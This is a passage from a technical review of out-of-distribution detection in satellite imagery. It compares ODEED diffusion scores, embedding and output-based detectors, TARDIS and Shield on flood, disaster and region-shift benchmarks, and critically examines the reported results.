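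### How ODEED scores an image

Unlike a one-step diffusion detector, which adds random noise, ODEED follows a fixed path from the image to a noisy version of it and back. The name stands for "ODE Encoding Decoding", and an ODE, or ordinary differential equation, is a rule that gives the rate of change at every point. In the diffusion framework that Le Bellier and Audebert used, the path obeys

d*x*/d*t* = (*x* − *D*_θ(*x*, *t*)) / *t*

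where *t* is the noise strength and *D*_θ(*x*, *t*) is the network's estimate of the clean image. As *t* rises, the image moves away from that estimate, and as *t* falls, it moves back towards it. The detector has three steps:

1. Encode: start from the clean image *x* and follow the path up to a chosen noise strength *t*₀.
2. Decode: follow the path back down to zero noise, which gives a reconstruction x̂.
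3. Score: measure the difference *d*(*x*, x̂), using either pixel error or LPIPS.

Following such a path exactly leads every image back to its starting point, even an unfamiliar image, as long as the network's output varies smoothly. ODEED's score must therefore come from errors made by the solver, the program that follows the path in a limited number of steps. Suppose a simple solver takes one step from noise strength 1 to 2, and the path's slope at the start is 0.5 per unit of noise, so a pixel's value rises by 0.5. If the slope at the new position is also 0.5, the step back cancels the change. If it is 0.8, the step back leaves the pixel 0.3 below its original value. The solver that Le Bellier and Audebert used averages two slopes in each step, which reduces these errors but does not remove them. A high score then means that the slope changes quickly along the path. This is plausible for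 images unlike the training data, but no theorem guarantees it.

The solver took 20 steps, or 5 when *t*₀ was below 1, because extra steps made the results worse at low noise. With two network passes per step in each direction, 20 steps need about 80 passes per image, or about 800,000 for an agency with 10,000 tiles.

### The SpaceNet 8 design

SpaceNet 8 is a public dataset of paired satellite images from before and after flooding in Germany and East Louisiana, with every road and building marked as flooded or not. Le Bellier and Audebert halved the resolution and cut the three-colour images into patches of 256 by 256 pixels. This gave 5,864 pairs for Germany and 17,660 for Louisiana. They set up three scenarios, each with a different definition of OOD:

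| Scenario | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| After a flood | Images from before the flood | Images of the same region from after it |
| Flooded areas | Images with no marked flooding, including some from after the flood | Images with at least one flooded road or building |
| Change of region | Pre-flood images of one region | Pre-flood images of the other |

They trained a separate diffusion model for each region on unlabelled pre-flood images. The embeddings came from DeepLabV3, a network that assigns a class to every pixel, which they trained on labelled pre-flood images of each region to recognise roads, buildings and background. A nearest-neighbour detector with *k* = 5 used its last-layer features, and several output-based detectors used its class scores.

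### Floods

The table gives AUROCs for the two flood scenarios. The "diffusion loss" row averages the reconstruction error over many noise strengths below *t*₀.

| Detector | After a flood, Germany | After a flood, Louisiana | Flooded areas, Germany | Flooded areas, Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (embedding) | 51.9% | 76.4% | 70.1% | 54.3% |
| Highest class probability | 52.6% | 41.1% | 67.4% | 61.0% |
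| Diffusion loss, linear weights | 49.2% | 53.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| One-step denoising, LPIPS | 74.5% | 90.9% | 60.5% | 76.8% |
| ODEED, pixel error | 65.6% | 69.0% | 83.6% | 86.9% |
| ODEED, LPIPS | 87.9% | 94.5% | 75.3% | 64.1% |

ODEED with LPIPS was clearly best at recognising images taken after a flood. With the threshold set to accept 95% of pre-flood images, it missed 20.5% of post-flood images in Germany and 24.6% in Louisiana, while nearest neighbours missed 80.7% and 38.9%. ODEED with pixel error was best at detecting flooded areas, missing 33.3% of flooded patches in Germany and 42.9% in Louisiana. Nearest neighbours missed 86.7% in Germany and all of them in Louisiana.

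The weak embedding results fit the argument that a network keeps only the information that helps with its training task. DeepLabV3 was trained to separate roads and buildings from everything else. Flooded and dry fields both count as background, so training did little to make the network represent them differently.

Le Bellier and Audebert suggest that the best measure differs between the scenarios because post-flood images look different as a whole, whereas a flooded street changes only part of an otherwise similar scene. LPIPS responds to overall appearance, so a small local change barely affects it.

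### A change of region

Nearest neighbours did much better when the images came from a different region. The last column of the next table averages two experiments, one with Germany as the familiar region and Louisiana as the unfamiliar one, and the other with the regions swapped.

| Detector | German experiment | Louisiana experiment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (embedding) | 93.6% | 80.9% | 87.3% |
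| One-step denoising, LPIPS | 79.6% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| ODEED, LPIPS | 54.3% | 68.3% | 61.3% |
| One-step denoising, pixel error | 86.3% | 33.5% | 59.9% |
| Autoencoder, pixel error | 84.9% | 28.3% | 56.6% |
| ODEED, pixel error | 41.2% | 60.9% | 51.1% |

The average AUROC helps show whether a score depends on the training data. Suppose a detector gave Louisiana images higher out-of-distribution scores whichever region it was trained on. If both experiments used the same test images, its AUROCs would average 50%. The two pixel-error scores that did well in the German experiment come close to this pattern. They seem mostly to measure how hard an image is to reconstruct, and Louisiana images are probably harder. Nearest neighbours and one-step denoising with LPIPS average far above 50%, so their scores reflect which region the detector was trained on.

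One-step denoising was competitive with nearest neighbours in AUROC, and slightly ahead in Louisiana (82.1% against 80.9%). But at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it missed 85.2% of the unfamiliar images in Louisiana, while nearest neighbours missed 38.6%. In the German experiment, one-step denoising with pixel error had the lowest such miss rate (FPR95) of any method, at 20.9%.

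Le Bellier and Audebert suspect that ODEED fails here because a diffusion model can reconstruct images of an unfamiliar region well when the noise is low. They also suggest that segmentation networks learn features more specific to their training region. If so, the same features that make these networks worse at mapping new regions make them better at detecting images from those regions.

### Why the autoencoder scored below chance

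For images taken after a flood, the autoencoder's AUROC was below 30% in both regions, whichever measure of difference it used. One-step denoising with pixel error was also below chance, at 28.8% and 42.2%. Le Bellier and Audebert report these figures without explaining them. A likely cause is that reconstruction error depends on how much detail an image contains as well as on how familiar it is. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, likewise warn that a diffusion model can rebuild unfamiliar inputs at least as well as familiar ones.

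Lower contrast alone could reverse the score, so that hazy images seem more familiar than clear ones. If an autoencoder recovers 90% of the variation in any image, a clear tile with a pixel variance of 0.04 has a reconstruction error of 0.004. Haze that halves the contrast reduces the variance to 0.01 and the error to 0.001, a quarter of the clear tile's error. Images taken after a flood may be hazier, duller or less sharp than the earlier ones.

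The results don't support smooth water well as an alternative explanation. In the flooded-areas scenario, the autoencoder's AUROC with pixel error was 57.9% in Germany and 68.5% in Louisiana, so flooded patches were somewhat harder to reconstruct than the rest. This evidence is not conclusive, because every patch labelled as flooded contains a building or a road, which are also hard to reconstruct.

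Javid and colleagues combine pixel reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive a diffusion model's internal features are to changes in the input, so both signals come from one generative model. They report an average AUROC about six points above the strongest rival detectors, and the feature score remained useful when reconstruction error was misleading.

A simple image statistic might also have detected these floods well. Average brightness had a better AUROC than either diffusion score in Le Bellier and Audebert's cloud test, but they did not try a baseline like this on SpaceNet 8. The autoencoder's score would separate earlier from later images fairly well if reversed, so a measure of contrast or sharpness might come close to some of the diffusion results without any training.

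### How much the flood results can support

ODEED requires choosing a noise strength, *t*₀, and the best value differed between scenarios. With pixel error, low noise was best for flooded areas and medium noise for images after a flood. With LPIPS, this was nearly reversed. Le Bellier and Audebert tuned *t*₀ on held-out validation images, and judging by their plots, a bad value could lower AUROC by 20 points or more. An agency that has never seen a flood in its region could not tune *t*₀ this way. The nearest-neighbour detector used *k* = 5 throughout.

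The choice between pixel error and LPIPS matters less for the overall comparison, since ODEED with LPIPS would still have beaten nearest neighbours in all four flood tests, by 5 to 36 points. An operator who also has to detect a change of region would do better with one-step denoising with LPIPS, which had an average AUROC of 77.4% over all six tests, compared with 74.1% for ODEED with LPIPS and 71.2% for nearest neighbours.

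All the images in the after-flood scenario's OOD set came from a later date, so they can differ from the training images in season, sunlight and haze as well as in flooding. They may also differ in sharpness, because SpaceNet 8's resolution ranges from 0.3 to 0.8 metres per pixel, according to *Data-Centric Benchmark for Label Noise Estimation and Ranking in Remote Sensing* (2026). ODEED might therefore have detected these other differences rather than the flooding.

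The flooded-areas scenario offers a rough check, because it counts dry images from after the flood as in-distribution. If half of its in-distribution images are from after the flood, a score that reacts only to the date would separate flooded patches from the earlier images as well as before, but would do no better than chance against the later dry ones. For ODEED with LPIPS, this gives an expected AUROC of about 69% in Germany and 72% in Louisiana. The actual figures were 75.3% and 64.1%, so the LPIPS version may have detected little beyond the date. ODEED with pixel error did better on flooded areas than on dates, so it is better evidence that a diffusion model can detect flooding itself. A test on two dry dates would show how much of the LPIPS result comes from acquisition conditions, but the 2024 study doesn't include one.

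The flood labels are incomplete. A patch counts as flooded only if it contains a flooded road or building, so a field under water counts as dry. Le Bellier and Audebert point out that the true FPR95 may therefore be lower than they report. A good detector of water would give those fields high scores, which would raise the threshold needed to accept 95% of the "dry" patches and cause more misses. The labels could also make a detector look better than it is. Every flooded patch contains a road or a building, while a dry one can be an empty field, so a score that is higher for built-up areas would have an AUROC above 50% even if it could not detect water. Comparing only patches with roads or buildings would remove this effect.

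The number of flooded test patches also seems to have been very small. In the flooded-areas scenario, all but one of the German FPR95 values are multiples of 1/15, and all but one of the Louisiana values are multiples of 1/35, as would happen if the test sets contained 15 and 35 flooded patches. In Germany, ODEED with pixel error would then have missed 5 patches and nearest neighbours 13. By a standard approximation, each German AUROC would have a standard error of roughly 7 points, so ODEED's lead of 13.5 points there could be chance. In Louisiana, the standard errors would be 4 to 5 points, and the lead of 32.6 points is much too large to be chance.

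The embedding-space detector used a weak encoder. The segmentation networks trained for at most 1,400 steps of 32 patches, or about 45,000 patches counting repeats, on a task with three classes. The diffusion models trained for 40,000 steps of 80 patches, or 3.2 million. A network pretrained on millions of satellite images would probably represent water better. The 2024 result is therefore evidence against embeddings from a small task-specific network, and much weaker evidence against embeddings in general.

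The energy score, an output-based detector, has the same AUROC (67.9%) and FPR95 (88.6%) in both regions for images taken after a flood, probably because of a copying error.

### Moving a detector to another region

Le Bellier and Audebert also tested each diffusion model on the region it had not trained on. ODEED with LPIPS lost little accuracy on images taken after a flood. Its AUROC in Germany fell from 87.9% to 84.0% with the Louisiana model, and in Louisiana the German model did as well as the local one. They see this as promising for use in places where the data keep changing. The result also fits the suspicion about dates. Every image of Louisiana should be out of distribution for a model trained only on Germany, so if the model still separates earlier from later images there, it may be reacting to some general difference in image quality.

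The results for flooded areas transferred less well. With pixel error, ODEED's AUROC fell from 83.6% to 70.0% in Germany and from 86.9% to 76.0% in Louisiana. With LPIPS in Germany, AUROC fell from 75.3% to 45.8%, which is below chance. Le Bellier and Audebert call the differences between models slight, which is accurate for images taken after a flood but not for flooded areas. The small test sets could account for part of the drop.

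Even when AUROC stays high in a new region, the threshold has to change. Suppose that 95% of dry German tiles score below 0.10, and that the German model gives dry Louisiana tiles scores of around 0.15. A threshold of 0.10 would then flag most of dry Louisiana. An operator can correct this by scoring a few hundred local images from before any flood and setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. This takes no flood images, but someone has to notice that the region has changed. The shift in scores was smaller at higher noise strengths. However, ODEED with LPIPS separated earlier from later images best at low noise, so a setting that transfers more easily may detect less.

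### Later satellite studies and Shield

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this comparison with a newer encoder. The closest studies test only one of the two approaches, against simpler methods, and several compare images of one place at two dates, which is easier than judging a single image.

Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart (2025), in *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, looked for burnt areas at five sites. They trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses each tile into 128 numbers, on Sentinel-2 images, then applied it to sharper commercial images with four bands. They scored each tile by the cosine distance between its embeddings before and after an attack, and avoided reconstruction error because earlier work had found it unreliable. The embedding comparison had higher recall and F1 than three methods that compare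 pixel values directly, including cosine distance on the raw pixels. Those three are conventional statistical methods, so the study shows that learned embeddings can beat simple pixel comparisons, but not that they beat a diffusion model.

Ramírez-Gallego (2026), in *On-board Remote-Sensing Foundation Models for Unsupervised Change Detection of Disaster Events*, used a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels on Landsat satellite images. The detector compares the embedding of each position in the later image with those of nearby positions in the earlier image, to allow for small misalignments, and takes the smallest cosine distance. Ramírez-Gallego compared this detector on eight disasters with PANN, which uses a physics-inspired network that needs no training, and scored both by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR).

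| Detector | Fires | Landslides | Floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained ResNet-50 | 71.4% | 73.1% | 33.0% |
| Pretrained ResNet-18 | 75.1% | 39.9% | 43.9% |
| PANN | 86.1% | 53.3% | 53.9% |

The pretrained ResNet-50 did much better on landslides and much worse on floods. In one of the two floods, the change was mostly in the river's colour, and Ramírez-Gallego suspects that the network responds more to changes in structure. This is weak evidence because there were only two floods and PANN maps changes at a coarser scale. But it agrees with the 2024 result that embeddings can miss water even when the encoder has trained on satellite images.

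Pixel-based methods have also advanced. Rouet-Leduc and Hulbert (2025), in *Anomaly detection in satellite imagery through temporal inpainting*, trained a network to predict how a place should look from a series of earlier images, and scored the difference between the prediction and the new image. On ground ruptures from the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey and Syria, the method could detect changes about three times fainter than its pixel-based baselines could.

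Shield, which researchers at two Chinese universities published in February 2026, is meant to run on the satellite itself. It uses an autoencoder but computes its score in embedding space. According to TranSpread's *New satellite AI detects disasters in near real time* (2026), Shield trains a small autoencoder on images from before a disaster, groups their embeddings into land-cover categories by k-means clustering, and fits a Gaussian to each category. When a new image arrives, Shield computes Mahalanobis distances from these Gaussians, first to find suspicious patches and then to find the affected pixels inside them. The satellite has to store only the Gaussians and the small network, not the earlier images.

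According to TranSpread, Shield's average F1 across landslides, floods, wildfires and deforestation was about 24% higher than that of ten other change-detection and anomaly-detection methods. In two large case studies, a flood in China and a wildfire in Hawaii, Shield cut storage by a factor of 5 to 239 and ran up to 136 times faster. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *New AI satellite framework detects disasters in near real-time*, adds that Shield's autoencoder is 381 times smaller than popular satellite foundation models. Performance starts to decline when a disaster covers more than 30% of the image, and the method is largely ineffective above 50%, so its advantage would disappear in the widest floods unless the operator used larger images.

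The 2024 study tested a similar method, which did much worse. Its autoencoder score combined Mahalanobis distance with reconstruction error, and for images after a flood its AUROC was 48.9% in Germany and 30.8% in Louisiana. One likely reason is that it used a single mean for all the training images, whereas Shield has a separate Gaussian for each kind of land cover. Fields, forest and streets have very different embeddings, and a single Gaussian wide enough to include them all can also include many unfamiliar images. The reconstruction term, which was misleading on its own, probably also made the combined score worse. Neither account of Shield names the ten rival methods, so Shield's results don't show how it would compare with ODEED.

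### Would a stronger encoder change the result?

Work on photographs suggests that it could. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests Mahalanobis distance, without class labels, on the embeddings of DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2. The average AUROC over nine detection tasks was 98.4% with a small encoder and 99.4% with a large one. On the hardest task, it was 86.4% with the small encoder and 97.0% with the large one.

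A stronger encoder's embeddings may still not reflect the change an operator cares about. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) finds that DINOv2 gives corrupted photographs nearly the same embeddings as clean ones, so nearest neighbours on those embeddings is unreliable for corrupted images. None of the encoders it tested with nearest neighbours reached an AUROC of 94% on all four benchmarks. Embeddings could similarly fail to reflect a flood that changes the colour of a river.

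Distance scores may be worse at detecting corrupted images when the encoder was pretrained on satellite images rather than photographs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 frozen encoders on satellite and aerial images with simulated clouds and other corruptions. The embeddings of the satellite-pretrained encoders moved less as the corruption grew, but lost just as much of the information needed for the task. At the heaviest cloud level, average accuracy fell to 15% while the models remained overconfident. With such an encoder, a distance score could rate a heavily clouded tile as ordinary even though the classifier gets it wrong.

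## Satellite experiments on detectors built from the trained model only

Most satellite studies of OOD detection include no pixel-based detector. They test how well a trained network's activations or class scores reveal unfamiliar images. The methods differ mainly in what else the operator must supply, which may be example outliers, unlabelled images from the new area, or a few labelled images per class.

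### Training with example outliers

Gawlikowski, Kruspe and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Satellite Image Classification*, trained a land-cover classifier on images from its own classes and on examples of unfamiliar images. Their model, a Dirichlet prior network, converts each class score *l*_k into a concentration α_k = e^(*l*_k). The concentrations define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, and their sum, α₀, is called the precision.

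Class scores of (3, 3, 3) and (−3, −3, −3) both give three classes a probability of one third each, but their precisions are about 60 and 0.15. High precision suits an image on the border between known classes, and low precision suits an unfamiliar image. The energy score equals −ln α₀, so it ranks images in the same order as the precision does. What differs is the training, which minimises

*L* = *L*_in + γ *L*_out

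*L*_in = −log *p*(*y*|*x*) − λ_in α′₀

*L*_out = *H*(*U*, *p*) − λ_out α′₀

Here *H*(*U*, *p*) penalises any departure from equal class probabilities, as in outlier exposure. The extra term α′₀ is the average of the class scores after a sigmoid maps each to between 0 and 1. Because λ_in is positive and λ_out is negative, training pushes the scores up for ID images and down for outliers.

The experiments used So2Sat LCZ42, a dataset of about half a million Sentinel-2 patches classified into 17 "local climate zones", such as dense high-rise or scattered trees. The baseline was a binary classifier trained to separate the ID images from the example outliers. The table gives AUROCs, using precision as the Dirichlet network's score.

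| ID images | Outliers in training | OOD images in the test | Binary classifier, new regions | Dirichlet network, new regions | Dirichlet network, training regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban areas | All other land | Water | 90.7% | 96.3% | 99.2% |
| Red band | Green band | Blue band | 60.3% | 85.2% | 95.0% |
| Urban areas and vegetation | Rock and pavement | Water | 53.7% | 86.9% | 95.5% |

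In the last test, the binary classifier barely beat chance. A boundary that separates rock from houses and trees does not necessarily put water on the same side as rock. The Dirichlet network did much better, but its AUROC fell by 3 to 10 points when the images came from regions outside the training set.

In a longer study, *An Advanced Dirichlet Prior Network for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing* (2022), Gawlikowski, Saha and colleagues added two collections of aerial photographs and tests with changes of sensor and region. They argue that the outliers only have to mark the edge of the ID data, so a model trained on Europe, with African images as outliers, could also flag Asian ones. This method still requires an operator to find suitable outliers. *Compact Feature Representation for Unsupervised Ood Detection* (2022) removes that requirement by confining the embeddings of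 ID images to a set of one-dimensional subspaces, which the embeddings of OOD images are unlikely to occupy.

### Nearest neighbours against class probability

In *Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, Dimitrić, Risojević and Simić (2023) built a detector using only ID images. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 on 27 urban classes from NWPU-RESISC45, a collection of overhead images, and held out its 18 rural classes as OOD data. The detector scored each image by the average cosine distance from its embedding to the five nearest training embeddings. They also tested the detector on food photographs, everyday objects from ImageNet, and PatternNet, a second collection of overhead images.

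| OOD images | Nearest neighbours, AUROC | Nearest neighbours, FPR95 | Highest class probability, AUROC | Highest class probability, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural scenes | 95.8% | 20.8% | 91.3% | 49.6% |
| Food | 99.7% | 1.0% | 92.7% | 46.6% |
| Everyday objects | 99.0% | 4.1% | 91.4% | 49.1% |
| Unseen classes in PatternNet | 86.7% | 29.4% | 83.7% | 49.0% |

Nearest neighbours performed best in every comparison. The PatternNet test is the hardest because its ID and OOD images both come from PatternNet, a new collection. Under the full-spectrum rule, the detector should accept a PatternNet image of an airport runway but flag one of a beach.

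These figures come from the most accurate of four versions of the network, which classified 95.3% of ID images correctly. Nearest-neighbour detection was better on both overhead test sets with a version that had 95.0% accuracy, reaching AUROCs of 96.4% for rural scenes and 89.8% for PatternNet. The choice of *k* had little effect on AUROC.

Nearest neighbours did far better here than on the German and Louisiana floods. A network that has to distinguish 27 kinds of scene probably retains more about the land than one that only separates roads and buildings from background. But the two studies also tested different kinds of change, so the cause is uncertain.

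### How TARDIS works

TARDIS, the detector of Ekim and colleagues, replaces labelled outliers with unlabelled images from wherever the operator wants to use the model. It leaves the trained network unchanged and has five steps:

1. Collect a set of ID images and a set of unlabelled images, which may be familiar or unfamiliar.
2. Run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer, and pool them into a vector *z* for each image.
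3. Set 30% of the vectors aside for validation, and group the rest into *k* clusters with k-means, which places each vector with the nearest cluster centre.
4. Calculate the share of ID images in each cluster. If it is at least a threshold *T*, label the whole cluster ID, and otherwise label it OOD. Ekim and colleagues call these surrogate labels.
5. Train a logistic regression on the vectors and surrogate labels. Its output, *g*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*w*·*z* + *b*))), is the suspicion score for new images.

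With *T* = 0.1, a cluster of 20 images gets the label ID if six of them are ID, but OOD if only one is. In the second case, the ID image is labeled OOD too.

Ekim and colleagues choose *k* and *T* by minimising *H* + *P*_mis − *P*_corr, where *H* measures how mixed the clusters are, *P*_mis is the share of ID images labelled OOD, and *P*_corr is the share labelled correctly. This objective would reach its minimum if every image had its own cluster, because no cluster would be mixed and no ID image would be mislabelled. But every unlabelled image would then count as OOD, however ordinary it was. A cap on *k* at 30% of the number of images keeps the search well short of this.

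The controlled experiments could not expose the weakness because all their unlabelled images were OOD, so labelling every one of them OOD would have been correct. Ekim and colleagues found that detection improved steadily as *k* increased and took this as support for the clustering, but the design makes such an improvement likely anyway. They also describe TARDIS as robust to different proportions of OOD images, which ranged from 15% to 46% in two examples. Those proportions refer to the ID and unlabelled images combined, so they do not show what happens when the unlabelled set contains familiar images.

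### Results on 17 setups

Ten of the setups each hold out one EuroSAT class, and the other seven change the place, time or disaster. One of those seven is the split between western and eastern Europe. The other six use a network that outlines buildings in xBD, a set of high-resolution satellite images taken before and after disasters. The table shows selected results. The upper bound is the same logistic regression trained on the true labels.

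| ID images | OOD images | TARDIS, AUROC | Upper bound, AUROC | TARDIS, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine other classes | Highway | 56% | 63% | 88% |
| Nine other classes | River | 81% | 87% | 57% |
| Nine other classes | Herbaceous vegetation | 88% | 93% | 29% |
| Nine other classes | Forest | 97% | 99% | 8% |
| Nine other classes | Sea and lake | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Western Europe | Eastern Europe | 89% | 91% | 37% |
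| Hurricane Matthew | Mexico earthquake | 94% | 96% | 19% |
| Nepal floods | US Midwest floods | 100% | 100% | 1% |

Ekim and colleagues do not state which class is positive for FPR95. Their logistic regression labels OOD images 1, so the positive class may be OOD.

The TARDIS paper concludes that its method nearly matches the upper bound in 13 of 17 setups, because the AUROCs did not differ significantly over ten runs. Highway is one of the 13, despite a gap of seven points. With ten noisy runs, a test can easily miss a real difference of that size. There also seem to be only 16 separate results, because the pair of Californian wildfires, Santa Rosa and Woolsey, appears twice with the roles reversed and identical figures.

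The paper's supplement shows that the results depend heavily on the layer. The next table gives the FPR95 of the upper-bound classifier on EuroSAT for four of the ten layers that Ekim and colleagues tried.

| OOD images | Layer 2 (first convolution) | Layer 48 | Layer 139 | Layer 211 (last convolution) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 83% | 21% | 8% | 24% |
| River | 47% | 2% | 1% | 9% |
| Herbaceous vegetation | 29% | 14% | 10% | 28% |
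| Sea and lake | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 32% | 9% | 23% | 77% |

The middle layers contain good evidence that a highway tile is unfamiliar, even though highways look almost undetectable in the main results. For eastern Europe, the last convolutional layer was by far the worst, so the usual choice of a layer at the end of the network would have worked badly there.

Of the pooling methods, taking the maximum over positions gave the lowest FPR95 in 9 of 15 experiments, so Ekim and colleagues preferred it. But on three of the four disaster pairs in that test, averaging gave an FPR95 between 0% and 6%, while the maximum gave one between 56% and 95%.

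Ekim and colleagues selected the best layer for each controlled experiment by its detection score, which an operator can't do because it requires knowing which images are OOD. Ekim and colleagues had the same problem in their worldwide run, and chose a middle layer because middle layers had often done well.

### A comparison that does not match the individual results

The paper also compares TARDIS with five other detectors. One of them, NAP, converts each activation pattern to zeros and ones and counts the entries that differ from the closest training pattern. The first six rows below are as reported, and the last two average the individual setups.

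| Detector | Unseen classes, AUROC | Unseen classes, FPR95 | Domain shift, AUROC | Domain shift, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 85% | 19% | 88% | 22% |
| Highest class probability | 90% | 23% | 92% | 25% |
| Energy | 89% | 20% | 91% | 22% |
| ReAct | 92% | 13% | 94% | 15% |
| NAP | 93% | 21% | 95% | 23% |
| TARDIS, as reported | 95% | 16% | 98% | 11% |
| TARDIS, average of setups | 88% | 34% | 95% | 20% |
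| Upper bound, average of setups | 91% | 28% | 96% | 15% |

The reported TARDIS averages are higher than its upper bound. Highways scored 56%, so the other nine classes would have to average more than 99% for all ten to average 95%. The reported standard deviation across the ten classes is 2 points, but the standard deviation of the individual results is about 12.

Neither the published workshop paper nor its supplement explains the mismatch. The comparison may have used better layers. On EuroSAT, the upper bound in the individual results is close to what the first convolutional layer achieves, and a middle layer would have raised it considerably. The disaster images fit this explanation less well. For a Portuguese wildfire, the best layer in the supplement has an FPR95 of 38%, while the main results give the upper bound as 6%. The labels are another possible cause, since the paper describes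 TARDIS as both trained and evaluated on surrogate labels. If the comparison scored TARDIS against those labels, the result could exceed the accuracy of any classifier scored against the true ones.

For four of the five competing methods, both AUROC and FPR95 are exactly two points higher under domain shift than with unseen classes. For the fifth, Mahalanobis distance, both are exactly three points higher. Such regularity would be unusual for results from different datasets and networks.

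If the individual results are right, TARDIS performs worse than ReAct and NAP on unseen classes and as well as NAP on domain shift. Ekim and colleagues claim only that TARDIS matches the best existing detectors, and they did not aim to maximise detection performance.

TARDIS also trains on unlabelled images from the same source as the OOD test images, while the other methods use only ID data. This is a realistic advantage for a mapping agency, which usually has the images it intends to map. But the detector might miss kinds of outlier that those images don't contain. Gawlikowski and colleagues' binary classifier had this problem, doing little better than chance on a kind of outlier it had not trained on. Similarly, a logistic regression fitted to unlabelled desert tiles might miss a flood. None of the 17 setups tests this. Ekim and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a substantial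 number of unlabelled images and regular updates to its clusters.

### Deserts, glaciers and the worldwide run

The worldwide run used a network trained on Fields of the World, a dataset of about 70,000 Sentinel-2 samples from 24 regions, labeled with farm field outlines. The network takes four spectral bands from the planting season and four from the harvest season. Ekim and colleagues used 500 training patches as ID data and sampled 1,200 patches with little cloud from random locations on land. They report sampling 50 training patches per country, so the 500 would represent only ten countries.

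TARDIS most often flagged deserts and icy regions, including the Sahara, Patagonia, the interior of Australia and Iceland's glaciers. But nobody labelled the 1,200 patches as familiar or unfamiliar, so AUROC cannot be calculated for this run, and a map of deserts and ice would look convincing even if it came from a very crude detector.

The share of flagged patches is also hard to interpret because the clusters are small. The paper sets the number of clusters at 360, but the supplement gives 150. If 70% of the 1,700 images (1,190) are clustered, a cluster holds on average either about three images or about eight. In clusters this small, a single ID image is enough for the label ID. If none of the 1,200 patches were really unfamiliar, and images fell into equal clusters at random, an unlabelled patch would share its cluster with no ID image, and so be labelled OOD, about 9% of the time with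 clusters of eight and about 50% of the time with clusters of three. The logistic regression would smooth out some of these accidental labels, but it's unclear how many.

Ekim and colleagues report that the detector takes 0.003 seconds per patch and could cover mainland Africa in under four hours on one graphics card. The arithmetic is right, since Africa's 29.77 million square kilometres make about 4.5 million patches of 6.55 square kilometres, which take 3.8 hours. However, this time covers only the logistic regression. The regression uses activations from the first decoder block of the field-mapping network, so the whole encoder has to process every patch first. The detector therefore adds little computation for an operator who runs the network anyway, but using it to screen a continent in advance would not save the encoder's computation.

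The only quantitative check compares TARDIS's suspicion scores with the mapping model's accuracy by country. Ekim and colleagues measured the skewness of the scores, which is high when most scores cluster at one end with a long tail towards the other. Countries with low skewness, such as Portugal, Cambodia and Vietnam, tended to have poor field maps. Across 21 countries and regions, skewness explains 16% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.16). If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

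### Image-text models and geospatial foundation models

*RS-OOD* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for operators with very few labels. It uses a frozen copy of RemoteCLIP, an image-text encoder pretrained on captioned satellite and aerial images. Training adjusts a text prompt for each known class and 16 general prompts for unfamiliar content. The method also gives more weight to important parts of the image and adds unlabelled images to the training set when the model classifies them confidently. The main experiments used 60 labelled images, four for each of 15 classes.

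Performance was low on all five test collections. The average AUROC rose from 54.5% with RemoteCLIP alone to 65.3% with the full method. The prompts contributed 5.7 points of this gain, the weighting of image regions 1.0 and the additional training images 4.1. FPR95 still averaged about 88%. Six established scores, including energy and the highest class probability, did worse on the same encoder, and 14 of their 30 AUROCs were below 50%.

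The design may explain much of this. Ji and colleagues note that the ID and OOD collections share some scene types. A beach can therefore count as familiar in one collection and unfamiliar in another, so a detector that correctly recognises beaches would lose points. The result is weak evidence about how image-text encoders handle classes that are truly new.

The paper also overstates its results in places. It describes virtually no overlap between ID and OOD scores on NWPU-RESISC45, but the AUROC there was 65.7%, so the scores ranked about a third of random ID-OOD pairs in the wrong order. The introduction reports a gain of 23.1 points on UC Merced, but the results section reports that gain on EuroSAT and only 8.9 points on UC Merced.

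Tests in 2026 of geospatial foundation models examined embeddings and confidence but did not compare detectors. Lehmann and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On two datasets of ordinary colour images, the error on clean images was 0.023 for satellite-pretrained encoders and 0.024 for general ones. Under severe simulated cloud, it rose to 0.44 for the satellite-pretrained encoders and 0.25 for the general ones. An output-based detector would therefore probably miss more clouded images with a satellite-pretrained encoder, because the model's predictions would still look confident.

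A change of region may be easier to detect from such embeddings. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, recovered geographic information from the embeddings that each of three foundation models produced for 284 European solar farms. Every image showed a solar farm, so the embeddings retained information about place that is unrelated to the class. This would help a detector flag a new region, but it could also cause alarms on solar farms that the model maps well.

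### No pixel-based baseline

Gawlikowski and colleagues (2021), Dimitrić and colleagues, Ekim and colleagues, and Ji and colleagues did not compare their methods with any input-space detector, such as a reconstruction error, a likelihood or even the average brightness of each band. Their results therefore can't show whether a trained network's activations reveal more than the image itself would.

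A simple measurement might have been enough for some of the tests. Ekim and colleagues' classifier separated sea-and-lake tiles perfectly at every layer, including the first convolutional layer, which has barely processed the pixels. Open water reflects very little near-infrared light, so a threshold on that band might do almost as well. Deserts and ice sheets differ from farmland in brightness and vegetation cover, so measuring those two properties might have flagged many of the patches in the worldwide run.

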